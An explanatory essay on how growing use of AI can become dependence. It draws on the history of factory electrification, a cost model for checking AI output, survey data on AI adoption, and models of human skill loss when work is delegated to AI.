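# How growing use of capable AI becomes dependence, and how foundational AI may become

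## What dependence on a technology is, and what makes a technology foundational

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human judgement, such as writing, programming, translating or reading a medical scan. Hospitals, schools, banks, government offices and many individuals use it. Some could stop tomorrow with little more than annoyance. Others have changed how they work, whom they employ and what they promise their customers, so stopping suddenly would do them real damage.

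Dependence on AI means that losing it would cause harm that substitutes could not remedy soon enough. A technology is foundational when most important activities depend on it, directly or through something else they need, and nothing could adequately replace it at short notice. Electric power is foundational in every industrial country. Whether AI is becoming foundational is a separate question from how capable or popular it is, though people often confuse these questions.

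### From capability to a foundational role

Capability is how hard a task an AI system can complete, and how reliably. Generality is how many different kinds of task one system can do without engineers rebuilding it for each. A chess program is very capable but has almost no generality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be both highly capable and highly general. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Deployment is putting a system to real use, as opposed to testing or demonstrating it.

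A capable and general system is worth deploying in many places. People who use it may rearrange their work around it, and may come to depend on it as a result. If enough important activities come to depend on the system, it is foundational. But this process can stop at any point.

A technology can be capable without being widely used. The engineer Frank Sprague introduced reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. But Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of factory power, that electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899. Large factories already had steam engines, and steam power was cheaper for them.

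A company can use AI heavily but depend on it rather little if it has a working fallback, meaning a tested way to carry on without the AI. For example, it may let an AI system answer nearly all its customers' calls but keep a staffed telephone line that it tests every month. The adoption rate, the share of people or firms that report using AI, is therefore weak evidence of dependence.

And dependence may stay local. A law firm might be helpless without one AI company's product but back at work within a week on a rival's. This is supplier dependence, which another AI company could relieve, and a thousand cases of it would not make AI foundational if the rivals had room for everyone. (The reverse also happens: a mediocre system can be very hard to remove. A hospital may dislike its scheduling software and have no other record of who is due in theatre.)

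### The two parts of a withdrawal loss

Take an invented office that produces 100 units of work a week. It brings in AI, reorganises, and reaches 130. Then it loses the AI, and in the first week without it manages only 85. The withdrawal loss, meaning the fall in output when people who have adjusted to AI lose it, is 45 units, and it has two parts:

130 − 85 = (130 − 100) + (100 − 85) = 30 + 15

The 30 is lost benefit, the extra output that AI had brought. The 15 is a shortfall below the old level, work the office could do before it had AI and now cannot, perhaps because the staff have forgotten how, the people who knew have left, or someone has thrown out the templates.

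The total doesn't show which of these has happened. A second office that goes from 100 to 145 and back to 100 also loses 45 units, but it ends where it started, still able to operate. A third goes from 100 to 105 with AI, then drops to 60 without it. AI hardly helped this office, but losing it leaves output two-fifths below where it started. A study of productivity gains would rank the second office first and the third last. That order is backwards as a ranking of dependence, because the gain measures how much AI adds, not whether the office could still work without it.

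Recovery time matters as much as the depth of the fall. If the first office's output rises steadily from 85 back to 100 units a week over two weeks, it loses ½ × 15 × 2 = 15 units, or 15 per cent of an ordinary week's output. If recovery takes a year, it loses 390 units, almost four weeks' output. The delay an activity can tolerate varies, from a month for a publisher's index to less than an hour for an emergency ward.

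Returning to the old level is often harmful, which this split overlooks. Suppose a clinic uses AI to see 130 patients instead of 100, and a nearby clinic closes because it is no longer needed. If the AI then fails and the first clinic returns smoothly to 100, there is no shortfall in the sense above, but 30 patients have nowhere to go. Once other people rely on the extra output, losing it does harm of its own. The old level can also shift for reasons unconnected with AI. If the first office had been on course to reach 110 anyway, its true shortfall would be 25 and its true benefit 20. The shortfall and recovery time are therefore the better guide to whether one user has lost the means to work without AI, but judging a whole economy's dependence also requires knowing who relies on the extra output. Outages and bans are useful evidence because these effects show up when the technology goes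 away, not in ordinary use.

### General-purpose technology and infrastructure

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it. They called this last property "innovational complementarities". For example, a better motor lets a machine-tool maker design a better lathe. Better lathes widen the market for motors, and the extra sales pay for further work on the motor. More of the gains therefore come from what users invent around the technology than from the technology itself.

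Later economists extended the label "general purpose technology" to waterwheels, lasers, the internet and the factory system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was being applied too widely, since history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. A more important limit here is that the three marks describe how far a technology reaches and what it adds, but not whether it has substitutes. A technology could have all three while its users still had a good alternative.

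The idea of infrastructure comes closer to dependence. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) describes infrastructure as embedded in other structures, social arrangements and technologies, and as supporting a task without having to be assembled again each time. Newcomers learn it as part of joining a group. It builds on what already exists, as optical fibres run along old railway lines. People normally overlook it until it breaks, such as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

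On this view, whether something is infrastructure depends on how people use it. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but not to a plumber working on the pipes. Star and Ruhleder therefore asked *when* something is infrastructure, and for whom, rather than what infrastructure is. They studied a largely unsuccessful shared computer system, which held genetic maps, directories and a newsletter and was built for a community of about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny worm. Over three years they visited 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 of these biologists. Most of those interviewed liked the system and said it was easy to use, but most had not signed on. Even the keenest laboratories had only one or two routine users each, and many biologists turned instead to the new general tools for finding things on the internet. The system did become working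 infrastructure for a few people, but the rest would hardly have noticed an outage.

A technology can thus be general-purpose without being infrastructure, because it can enter many sectors as an addition to older methods that still work. The opposite case exists too. The only bridge to an island is infrastructure for everyone who lives there, and nobody would call it a general-purpose technology. A foundational technology needs the breadth of the one idea and the embeddedness of the other, and it also needs the lack of a quick substitute, which neither idea guarantees. (Star and Ruhleder noted that infrastructure may well have a backup.)

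Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI increasingly works as "societal infrastructure" because it affects society broadly, plays an essential part in daily life and needs collective management. To show that its part is essential, they point out that AI systems help decide who gets credit, a job interview or welfare payments. This is good evidence of influence, and it may well justify their main proposal that the public should have a say in how AI develops, but it is not yet evidence of dependence. An applicant whose loan depends on an AI system's score has a great deal at stake in how the system works, but the bank might be able to go back to using loan officers next week. The paper's argument would be the same whether or not the bank could do so.

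### How electric power became foundational in American factories

Factory electrification is the standard historical case, largely because of the work of the economic historian Paul David. He used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why rapid innovation in electronics had brought disappointing gains in productivity. The case also shows, step by step, how a technology goes from useful to very hard to remove.

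In most American factories of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, production stopped in a whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

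The first factory owners to use electricity, from about 1883, changed as little as they could, replacing the engine with a motor and leaving the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. As long as the engines stayed in place and in repair, a mill like that benefited from electricity while giving up very little.

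In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts, an arrangement known as unit drive, which became usual only after the First World War. The main attraction was that the machines could now stand in the order in which the work passed through them. Cranes could also move freely under a ceiling clear of belts, and an owner could extend the building without stopping production. Manufacturers reported 20 or 30 per cent more output, and sometimes more than that, from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Even a large energy saving mattered little by comparison, because energy was, by Devine's estimate, only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production.

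Those gains took a long time to appear in the statistics. David and Wright found that American manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour used, grew by less than one per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than five per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. They attribute much of the delay to existing plants designed for steam or water power, which made no financial sense to scrap while they still worked. Cheap power from regional utilities became available only after about 1914, and the money to build new plants only in the 1920s. Electricity was only part of the cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier, and employers were reorganising labour at the same time as machinery.

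Meanwhile, the electric share of the capacity for driving factory machinery rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. More than half of that capacity was therefore electric *before* the productivity surge. Anyone who judged electricity by its measured benefit in 1919 would have thought it only modestly important, even though factories were already losing other ways to drive their machines.

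Factories lost the ability to return to steam drive in two ways. First, buildings designed for unit drive could have a single storey and a lighter frame, because their roofs and walls no longer carried heavy shafting, and they would have needed major reconstruction to go back to steam drive. Second, factories came to buy more of their electricity. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity on their own premises, but ten years later they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of it from utilities. The utilities' turbines still ran on steam, but they were off site and belonged to the utilities.

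With unit drive, a faulty motor stopped one machine, where a broken shaft had once stopped a whole room of them, but a fault at the power station could now stop many factories together. Employers seem to have worried about stoppages. David and Wright cite the "vulnerability of electrified plant systems to disruption" as one reason for the higher premium on steady, long-serving workers in these years.

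Devine documents how electricity displaced steam but not how much factories lost when the supply was interrupted, so we can only infer how much a factory in 1929 would have lost without electricity. It is fairly safe to infer a large loss for a plant with no engine, no shafts and no roof that could support them. The inference is weaker for older plants, some of which kept motor-driven shafts into the 1960s.

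The case gives no timetable for AI. David (2000) wrote in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation and regulation, which typically take decades to put in place and may not pay off even then. The pace also depends on more than the technology. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones, having avoided many of the pioneers' mistakes.

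Utilities had little success selling power for machinery to manufacturers who already generated their own. They did better with firms that were putting up new buildings. Many of these firms were too small to afford a power plant, and in some places the small firms were the main source of growth in demand. A firm that started out on purchased electricity had no earlier way of working to return to. Unlike the invented office, it had no old output level of 100, and all of its output depended on the supply.

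## Why more capable and more general AI is put to more uses

AI usually competes with a person who already does the task, whereas an electric motor had to compete with the steam engine a factory already owned. AI's wrong answers can also look just like its right ones, so someone may have to check its answers, and checking often costs more than the AI itself.

### When AI is worth using on a task

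Suppose a person can do a task at cost *h*. An AI system attempts it at cost *a*, someone checks the result at cost *c*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Assume for now that the checker catches every failure and that a person then redoes the task from the beginning. The average cost with AI is

a + c + (1 − p)h

and the cost without it is *h*. AI is therefore cheaper when

p > (a + c)/h

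Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to write a report, and using AI costs as much as one minute of that person's time. If checking the AI's report takes 14 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 25 per cent of the time (15/60) to be worth using. If checking takes 45 minutes, perhaps because the checker has to reread every original document, the AI has to succeed more than about 77 per cent of the time (46/60). An AI that succeeds half the time saves the equivalent of 15 minutes per report on average in the first case and wastes 16 in the second.

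So even an unreliable system can be worth using if people can spot its mistakes quickly. Someone who asks for a word they have forgotten, for example, will usually recognise it at once. But if checking the report took an hour, a checked AI report would cost more than a human one even if the AI never failed.

The assumption that a person starts again from nothing is often too harsh. If a failed draft saves half the writing, the threshold in the 45-minute case drops from 77 to about 53 per cent. Letting the AI try again, on the other hand, leaves the threshold where it was. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get a success, at a total cost of (a + c)/p, and this is less than *h* under exactly the same condition as before. (That supposes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A system that has just failed at something is probably more likely than usual to fail at it again.)

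### Errors that checking misses

Checkers miss things. Let *m* be the share of failures they miss, and *L* the cost of each one they miss. A failure then costs, on average,

K = (1 − m)h + mL

and AI pays when

p > 1 − (h − a − c)/K

If the checker misses nothing, *K* equals *h* and this is the earlier rule again.

In the example of the report that takes 14 minutes to check, suppose the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure leads to ten hours of corrections and apologies. *K* is then 54 + 60 = 114 minutes, and the success rate required of the AI rises from 25 to about 61 per cent. If each missed failure leads to 100 hours of such work, the required rate is about 93 per cent.

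A fair comparison also has to count people's mistakes. If one in twenty of the writer's own reports contains a ten-hour mistake, each human report takes 90 minutes on average once mistakes are included, and the AI's threshold falls from 61 to about 47 per cent.

The same arithmetic gives the failure rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Leaving aside the writer's own mistakes, a checked report takes an average of 15 minutes plus 114 minutes times the failure rate, and an unchecked one takes 1 minute plus 600 minutes times the failure rate. The two are equal at a failure rate of about 3 per cent. At 98 per cent success, the office saves time on average by sending every report out unread, although one in fifty is wrong.

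An office may stop checking an AI's reports much sooner if other people bear the loss from bad ones. If customers bear nine-tenths of that loss, the office loses only 60 minutes when it misses a failure. Redoing the report would take just as long, so the office has no financial reason to check. Wide use of AI on a task can therefore mean that the AI is reliable, or that somebody else bears the loss when it isn't.

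### How longer time horizons and lower prices add uses

The usual measure of how hard a task AI can complete is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve linking each system's success rate to the time a person needs. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

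The best system in that study had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent success, but only about a quarter of an hour at 80 per cent. Later systems have much longer horizons, but the gap still matters because a system fails half the time on tasks at the longer horizon. In the example, a 50 per cent success rate is good enough for reports that take 14 minutes to check, but far too low for the office to stop checking.

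Suppose that system's successor has horizons four times as long, so that it succeeds at 80 per cent of hour-long tasks. The report that takes 45 minutes to check, which needed a 77 per cent success rate, now becomes worth giving to AI. A doubling of the horizon that left success at 70 per cent would have added no uses in this example. Steady progress in capability can therefore add many uses at once or hardly any, depending on how many tasks require a success rate that AI has newly reached. Office work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and definite scoring, so AI may succeed less often at work than its horizon suggests.

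Price affects the threshold through *a*. Halving the AI's cost lowers the threshold for the hour-long report only from 25 to about 24 per cent, because most of the expense is the checker's time. Price matters much more for small jobs done in large numbers. If sorting a message takes a person half a minute and the AI costs the equivalent of 0.4 minutes, the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, even if spotting failures takes no time. Cutting the AI's price by three-quarters lowers that threshold to 20 per cent.

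Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers pay for AI. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), the average price of a million tokens fell 21 per cent in one month in the autumn of 2026. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so it doesn't exactly track the price of a fixed capability. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Ramp's economist attributed the decline to lower prices for the best models and improvements in models at every level.

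Ramp's customers spent barely more on tokens in October, but tokens had become cheaper, so they must have bought over a quarter more. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that usage also grew in the two months before, while token spending rose only 1.5 per cent. People do seem to use AI more when it is cheaper. But a longer answer to the same question also takes more tokens, so the increase may reflect fewer new uses than it appears to.

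### What generality adds

Before an organisation uses AI for even one task, it may have to review the system's security, sign a contract, connect the system to its files and train its staff. If this one-off integration costs *F* and the organisation then uses the system for *n* kinds of task, the average integration cost per kind of task is only *F*/*n*.

Suppose bringing in an AI system takes 100 hours of staff time (*F*), and the office writes 80 of the easily checked reports a year. If AI saves 15 minutes on each report, it saves 20 hours a year. A system that could do nothing else would take five years to save as much time as it took to bring in. A general system that does ten kinds of task, each saving 20 hours a year, would do so in six months, though no single task would have justified bringing it in. After that, the office gains from any further use that passes the simple test of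 p > (a + c)/h, however small.

Some of the cost is not shared in this way. A system that writes good letters may still need access to customer records, and a new procedure for using it, before it can deal with complaints. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 per cent of firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Many of those firms are small and may have few functions to apply it in, but the finding still suggests that extending a general system to a second or third use adds substantial cost.

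For one person with a chatbot, *F* is close to nothing. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a 70-year-old shop assistant at the American hardware chain Home Depot who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical goods. An art teacher in California first used a chatbot to get the tone of her notes to parents right, and later used one for recommendation letters. A company would probably not build a product for either of them. They found these uses themselves because they knew their own jobs, much as machine-tool makers found uses for a better motor.

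Users seem to give AI a broader range of tasks over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports this pattern for ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, a product manager at OpenAI said that early use was mostly writing and coding, and that over the past year users had moved into looking up people, places and products and asking about money and health. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. Some of the broadening may also have come from changes to the product, such as better access to current information.

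Workers can find their own uses for AI, and these uses can spread without anyone in charge deciding on them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while only 18 per cent of firms used it in a business function. An organisation where AI use spreads this way may not know which of its tasks involve AI, and would then struggle to plan for doing them without it.

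### How many people and firms use AI

Published figures for AI use range from about 20 per cent to about 90 per cent. The lowest come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which uses a fortnightly survey of American businesses. The quarterly data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), come from workers' own answers, as do the data in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026), compares surveys of firms, workers and executives. The highest figure comes from an international survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), presents alongside American surveys.

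| Source | What counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 3 May 2026 | 19.8% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, giving each firm weight by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed US adults who use generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
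| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Allen | US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Benaich, on McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

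The estimates differ mostly because each source counts different things. The Census survey gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, as Allen points out, but these firms employ only 27 per cent of workers. The 0.9 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56 per cent, and they use AI more. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census figure for the months the working paper covers from 18 per cent to 32 per cent.

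The executives' figure is higher still because it includes a firm's whole workforce if any part of the firm uses AI. Allen treats it as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools. The figure falls to 54 per cent if AI means only large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

Survey wording also affects how much AI use firms report. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple jobs such as drafting emails. It then began to ask about any business function. Allen found that reported use rose by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. There is no reason to think that firms' behaviour changed so suddenly, so the jump between the old and new figures is largely due to the change of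 question.

Ramp's figure covers only its own customers. Benaich notes that it misses free tools and anything a customer buys outside Ramp, and that a payment doesn't show that anybody used the product. These limits are easy to forget when repeating the figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, said in October that more than half of "all businesses" had paid for AI in September, a claim that appears to rest on Ramp's data.

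Surveys of AI use among small businesses can give very different results depending on whom they sample. Fewer than 20 per cent of firms with four or fewer employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts small-business use at 66 per cent in a report reproduced in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The bank Goldman Sachs found 86 per cent in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but it surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its own training programme for entrepreneurs. Some of these surveys also define "small" to include much larger firms than others do. The Census survey is by far the best guide to the share of all American firms that use AI, though it probably misses some light use that respondents don't think worth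 reporting.

OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By December 2026 the company claimed more than 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million paid, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check these figures, which also count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

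### Occasional use and core work

Dependence is more likely where AI does a large share of an organisation's core work, but such use is much less common than adoption rates suggest. In August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work, but only 16 per cent of all employees used it every day. Only 14 per cent of employees at organisations that had brought in AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there.

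Working hours give a better idea of how much workers use AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted with only 6.3 per cent of all work hours and saved 2.2 per cent. If users work about as many hours as other people, AI helps with roughly a sixth of their working time. The respondents estimated these hours themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

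In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but that the executives who answered used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent of them never used it. Only 7 per cent reported using it for more than five hours a week, according to *High hopes* (Klement, 2026). Executives' habits are a poor guide to how much a firm's programmers use AI, but they show that a firm can say it uses AI while using it very little.

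The Tribune reports that 86 per cent of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations, by their owners' own judgement. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, recorded what workers actually did. It tracked 120,620 workers in the second quarter of 2026 and classed 2 per cent of them as having built AI into their workflows. That figure is only a rough indication, because ActivTrak drew up the categories and also sells advice on building AI into workflows.

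Spending follows a similar pattern, except at a small group of firms that spend far more. In October 2026 the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee on AI, about the price of one chatbot subscription for every employee or two. The median firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200 per employee, over 600 times as much. That top 1 per cent, mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital, supplied 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The top firms' monthly spending is difficult to see as experimentation, and AI is plainly part of their core work or of the products they sell.

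Customer service may be going the same way. Its share of the spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2026 to 13.3 per cent in October. The data come from one company, and a handful of large customers could account for the rise.

Some firms also use agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that used AI, 18 per cent had agents and 86 per cent used ordinary chatbots.

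Ramp's economists reasoned that software working by itself would also run at weekends, so a growing number of agents should raise the weekend share of AI use. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent at the end of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, as Freedom Bunker recounts. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

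That conclusion is probably right about most use, but the test could miss many agents. If total use had tripled over the period, Sunday use would have almost doubled even as its share fell. And an agent that answers business customers or processes invoices will be busiest on weekdays because its work arrives then.

Hardly any of these surveys cover what would happen if AI went away. The Chamber of Commerce asked a similar question, and 78 per cent of small businesses that used AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business. The Chamber had an interest in that answer because it opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. A business could also lose the benefit of faster growth and still be able to do what it did before.

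### Whether adoption has kept pace with capability

The share of firms using AI has grown more slowly than AI's capability, which suggests that capability is not all that limits its use. A horizon that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year. By Allen's figures, the share of American firms using AI rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 on the old Census question, which works out at a rise from a little under 6 per cent to a little under 10. On the new question, the share was about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 and 19.8 per cent in May 2026. The Census Bureau found no significant change over those months among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

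AI use at work even appeared to fall in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. But when Bick and colleagues surveyed workers themselves, use rose from 37.4 to 40.7 per cent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and it kept rising in 2026. The apparent fall may have been noise, or firms may have lost interest while their employees did not. Nobody seems to have claimed that AI became less capable in those months, so a change in capability can't explain a fall in use.

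Directly comparing the growth rates understates the effect of capability on use, though, because a time horizon can keep doubling while an adoption rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The adoption rate also counts a firm once, whether it has one use for AI or fifty. How much workers use AI has grown faster than the share who use it. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* reports that 4 per cent of American employees used AI daily in 2023 and 21 per cent used it at all. By August 2026 Gallup put daily use at four times its 2023 level and any use at two and a half times. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose by about half, and the share of workers using generative AI by about a third. Over the same 21 months, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would have grown eightfold.

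The rule for a single task explains some of this lag. Better AI raises *p*, but by itself it does little to shorten the time a person needs to check a contract, and nothing to reduce the loss when a bad contract gets through. The integration cost *F* may be falling slowly, since it is mostly meetings, training and legal review. Individuals, who can skip most of these, have taken up AI faster than firms. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half in the year to October 2026, from a very large base.

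AI use also grows for reasons other than capability. Prices have fallen, and software companies have added AI to products that firms already had. Among small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 54 per cent used features inside software such as Microsoft 365, The Tribune reports. Managers also influence use. In Gallup's data, employees in organisations with AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently if they strongly agreed that their manager supported it, though managers may simply be keener on AI where it works well. None of the surveys cited here separates these influences from the effect of better AI.

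Capability better explains *where* people use AI. According to Gallup, 44 per cent of employees in technology used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services. In the other seven industries Gallup tracks, 8 to 17 per cent did. Technology firms employ many programmers, who can test much of what AI gives them by running it, so the rule predicts heavy use there. But people in all three industries also work mostly at computers and tend to have employers who can pay for new software. These conditions would produce much the same ranking even if the effort of checking made no difference.

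## How people lose the skill to work without AI

A programmer who gives most of the coding to AI spends the day reviewing code and writes little. Because the AI does a task better or faster, the person can end up handing over more of the work and getting less practice. Skill fades without practice, so the AI looks better by comparison even if it hasn't changed, and the person may then hand over even more. In the invented office, this is one way for output without AI to fall from 100 units to 85.

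The cycle of losing skill and relying more on AI can stop before the skill is gone. Practice also builds skill, and someone who becomes better than the AI at a task has a reason to go back to doing it themselves.

### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put the loop into two equations. Let *S* be a person's skill at a repeated task, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of those tasks that the person gives to AI. The AI's own skill on the same scale is *A*, which stays fixed. Then

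dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − D)(1 − S) − λDS]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The left-hand sides are the rates at which skill and delegation change over time. In the skill equation, (1 − D)(1 − S) is learning from practice, which is faster when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The term λDS is forgetting, and λ sets its strength relative to learning. In the delegation equation, (1 − S)² is the average error in the person's own work, and (1 − A)² is the average error in the AI's. The person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, and κ sets how quickly they react. The factors S(1 − S) and D(1 − D) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi present these factors as a modelling choice and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

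If the person never changed how much they delegated, skill would settle at

S = (1 − D)/(1 − D + λD)

With λ at 2, someone who always gave a quarter of the work to AI would end up with a skill of 0.6, whether they began as a novice or an expert. If people instead adjust the share they delegate, *D*, to what they see, the model has two stable outcomes. The person either has full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything.

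There is also a balance point between these outcomes, where *S* equals *A* and *D* equals (1 − A)/(1 − A + λA). Here the person is exactly as good as the AI, and learning cancels forgetting. The balance is unstable, so any small move away from it tends to grow. A boundary runs through this point, rising from no delegation at zero skill to full delegation at full skill. People who delegate more than the boundary for their skill level end with no skill, and people who delegate less end with full skill. A beginner can therefore cross it by delegating quite little, while an expert would have to delegate most of the work.

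### Two people who start close together

Suppose Ruth and Omar both have a skill of 0.5 and use an AI whose skill is also 0.5. With λ at 2 and κ at 3, the values Huang and Vishnoi use by default, the boundary at that skill lies at a delegation of one third. Ruth gives the AI 25 per cent of her tasks and Omar gives it 40 per cent. Solving the equations step by step gives these paths:

| Time | Ruth's skill | Ruth's delegation | Omar's skill | Omar's delegation |
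|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 12% | 0.36 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1% | 0.12 | 99% |

Ruth practises enough to improve and is soon better than the AI, so she takes work back and practises more. Omar forgets slightly faster than he learns and falls behind the AI, so he hands over more work. By the model's standard, neither makes a mistake, because each moves work to whichever is currently better at it, the person or the AI. Nobody has fitted these values to real people, so the unit of time could be a week or a year.

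If Ruth gets a better AI, with a skill of 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 11 per cent. Since the boundary rises with skill, it must lie at or below 11 per cent at Ruth's skill of 0.5, well below the 25 per cent she delegates. Her skill still rises at first, because she does three-quarters of the tasks herself. But the AI is more skilled than she is, so she keeps delegating more, and forgetting overtakes learning before she can catch up. A more capable AI therefore widens the range of starting points that end in low skill, because people have to become more skilled before they no longer have a reason to delegate.

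Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse with it than they would have without it, even if they do better at first. The proof relies on the assumption that practice alone would bring everyone to perfect skill, and so past any imperfect AI. Where an AI is better than any person could become, delegating doesn't lower performance as long as the AI is available, but the person loses the ability to work without it.

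The basic model also assumes that people learn nothing from reading the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi drop this assumption in one variant. People can still end up with low skill, but their skill stays above zero. If they learn from the AI's output as strongly as they forget, those who delegate everything end up with half the AI's skill. In another variant, where people misjudge the AI, those who overrate it are more likely to end up with low skill.

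### Whether lost skill can return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come to a bleaker view, in which fully lost skill stays lost even after the AI has gone. In the same notation, their equation for skill is

dS/dt = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The number ε, set at 0.01, allows for relearning from nothing.

If ε were zero, a person with no skill would never regain any, however much they practised, because the learning term would be zero. For the same reason, no beginner could ever learn the skill. The loss would be permanent because of the assumption that people need some skill in order to learn more, so it would be just as permanent if AI had played no part in it.

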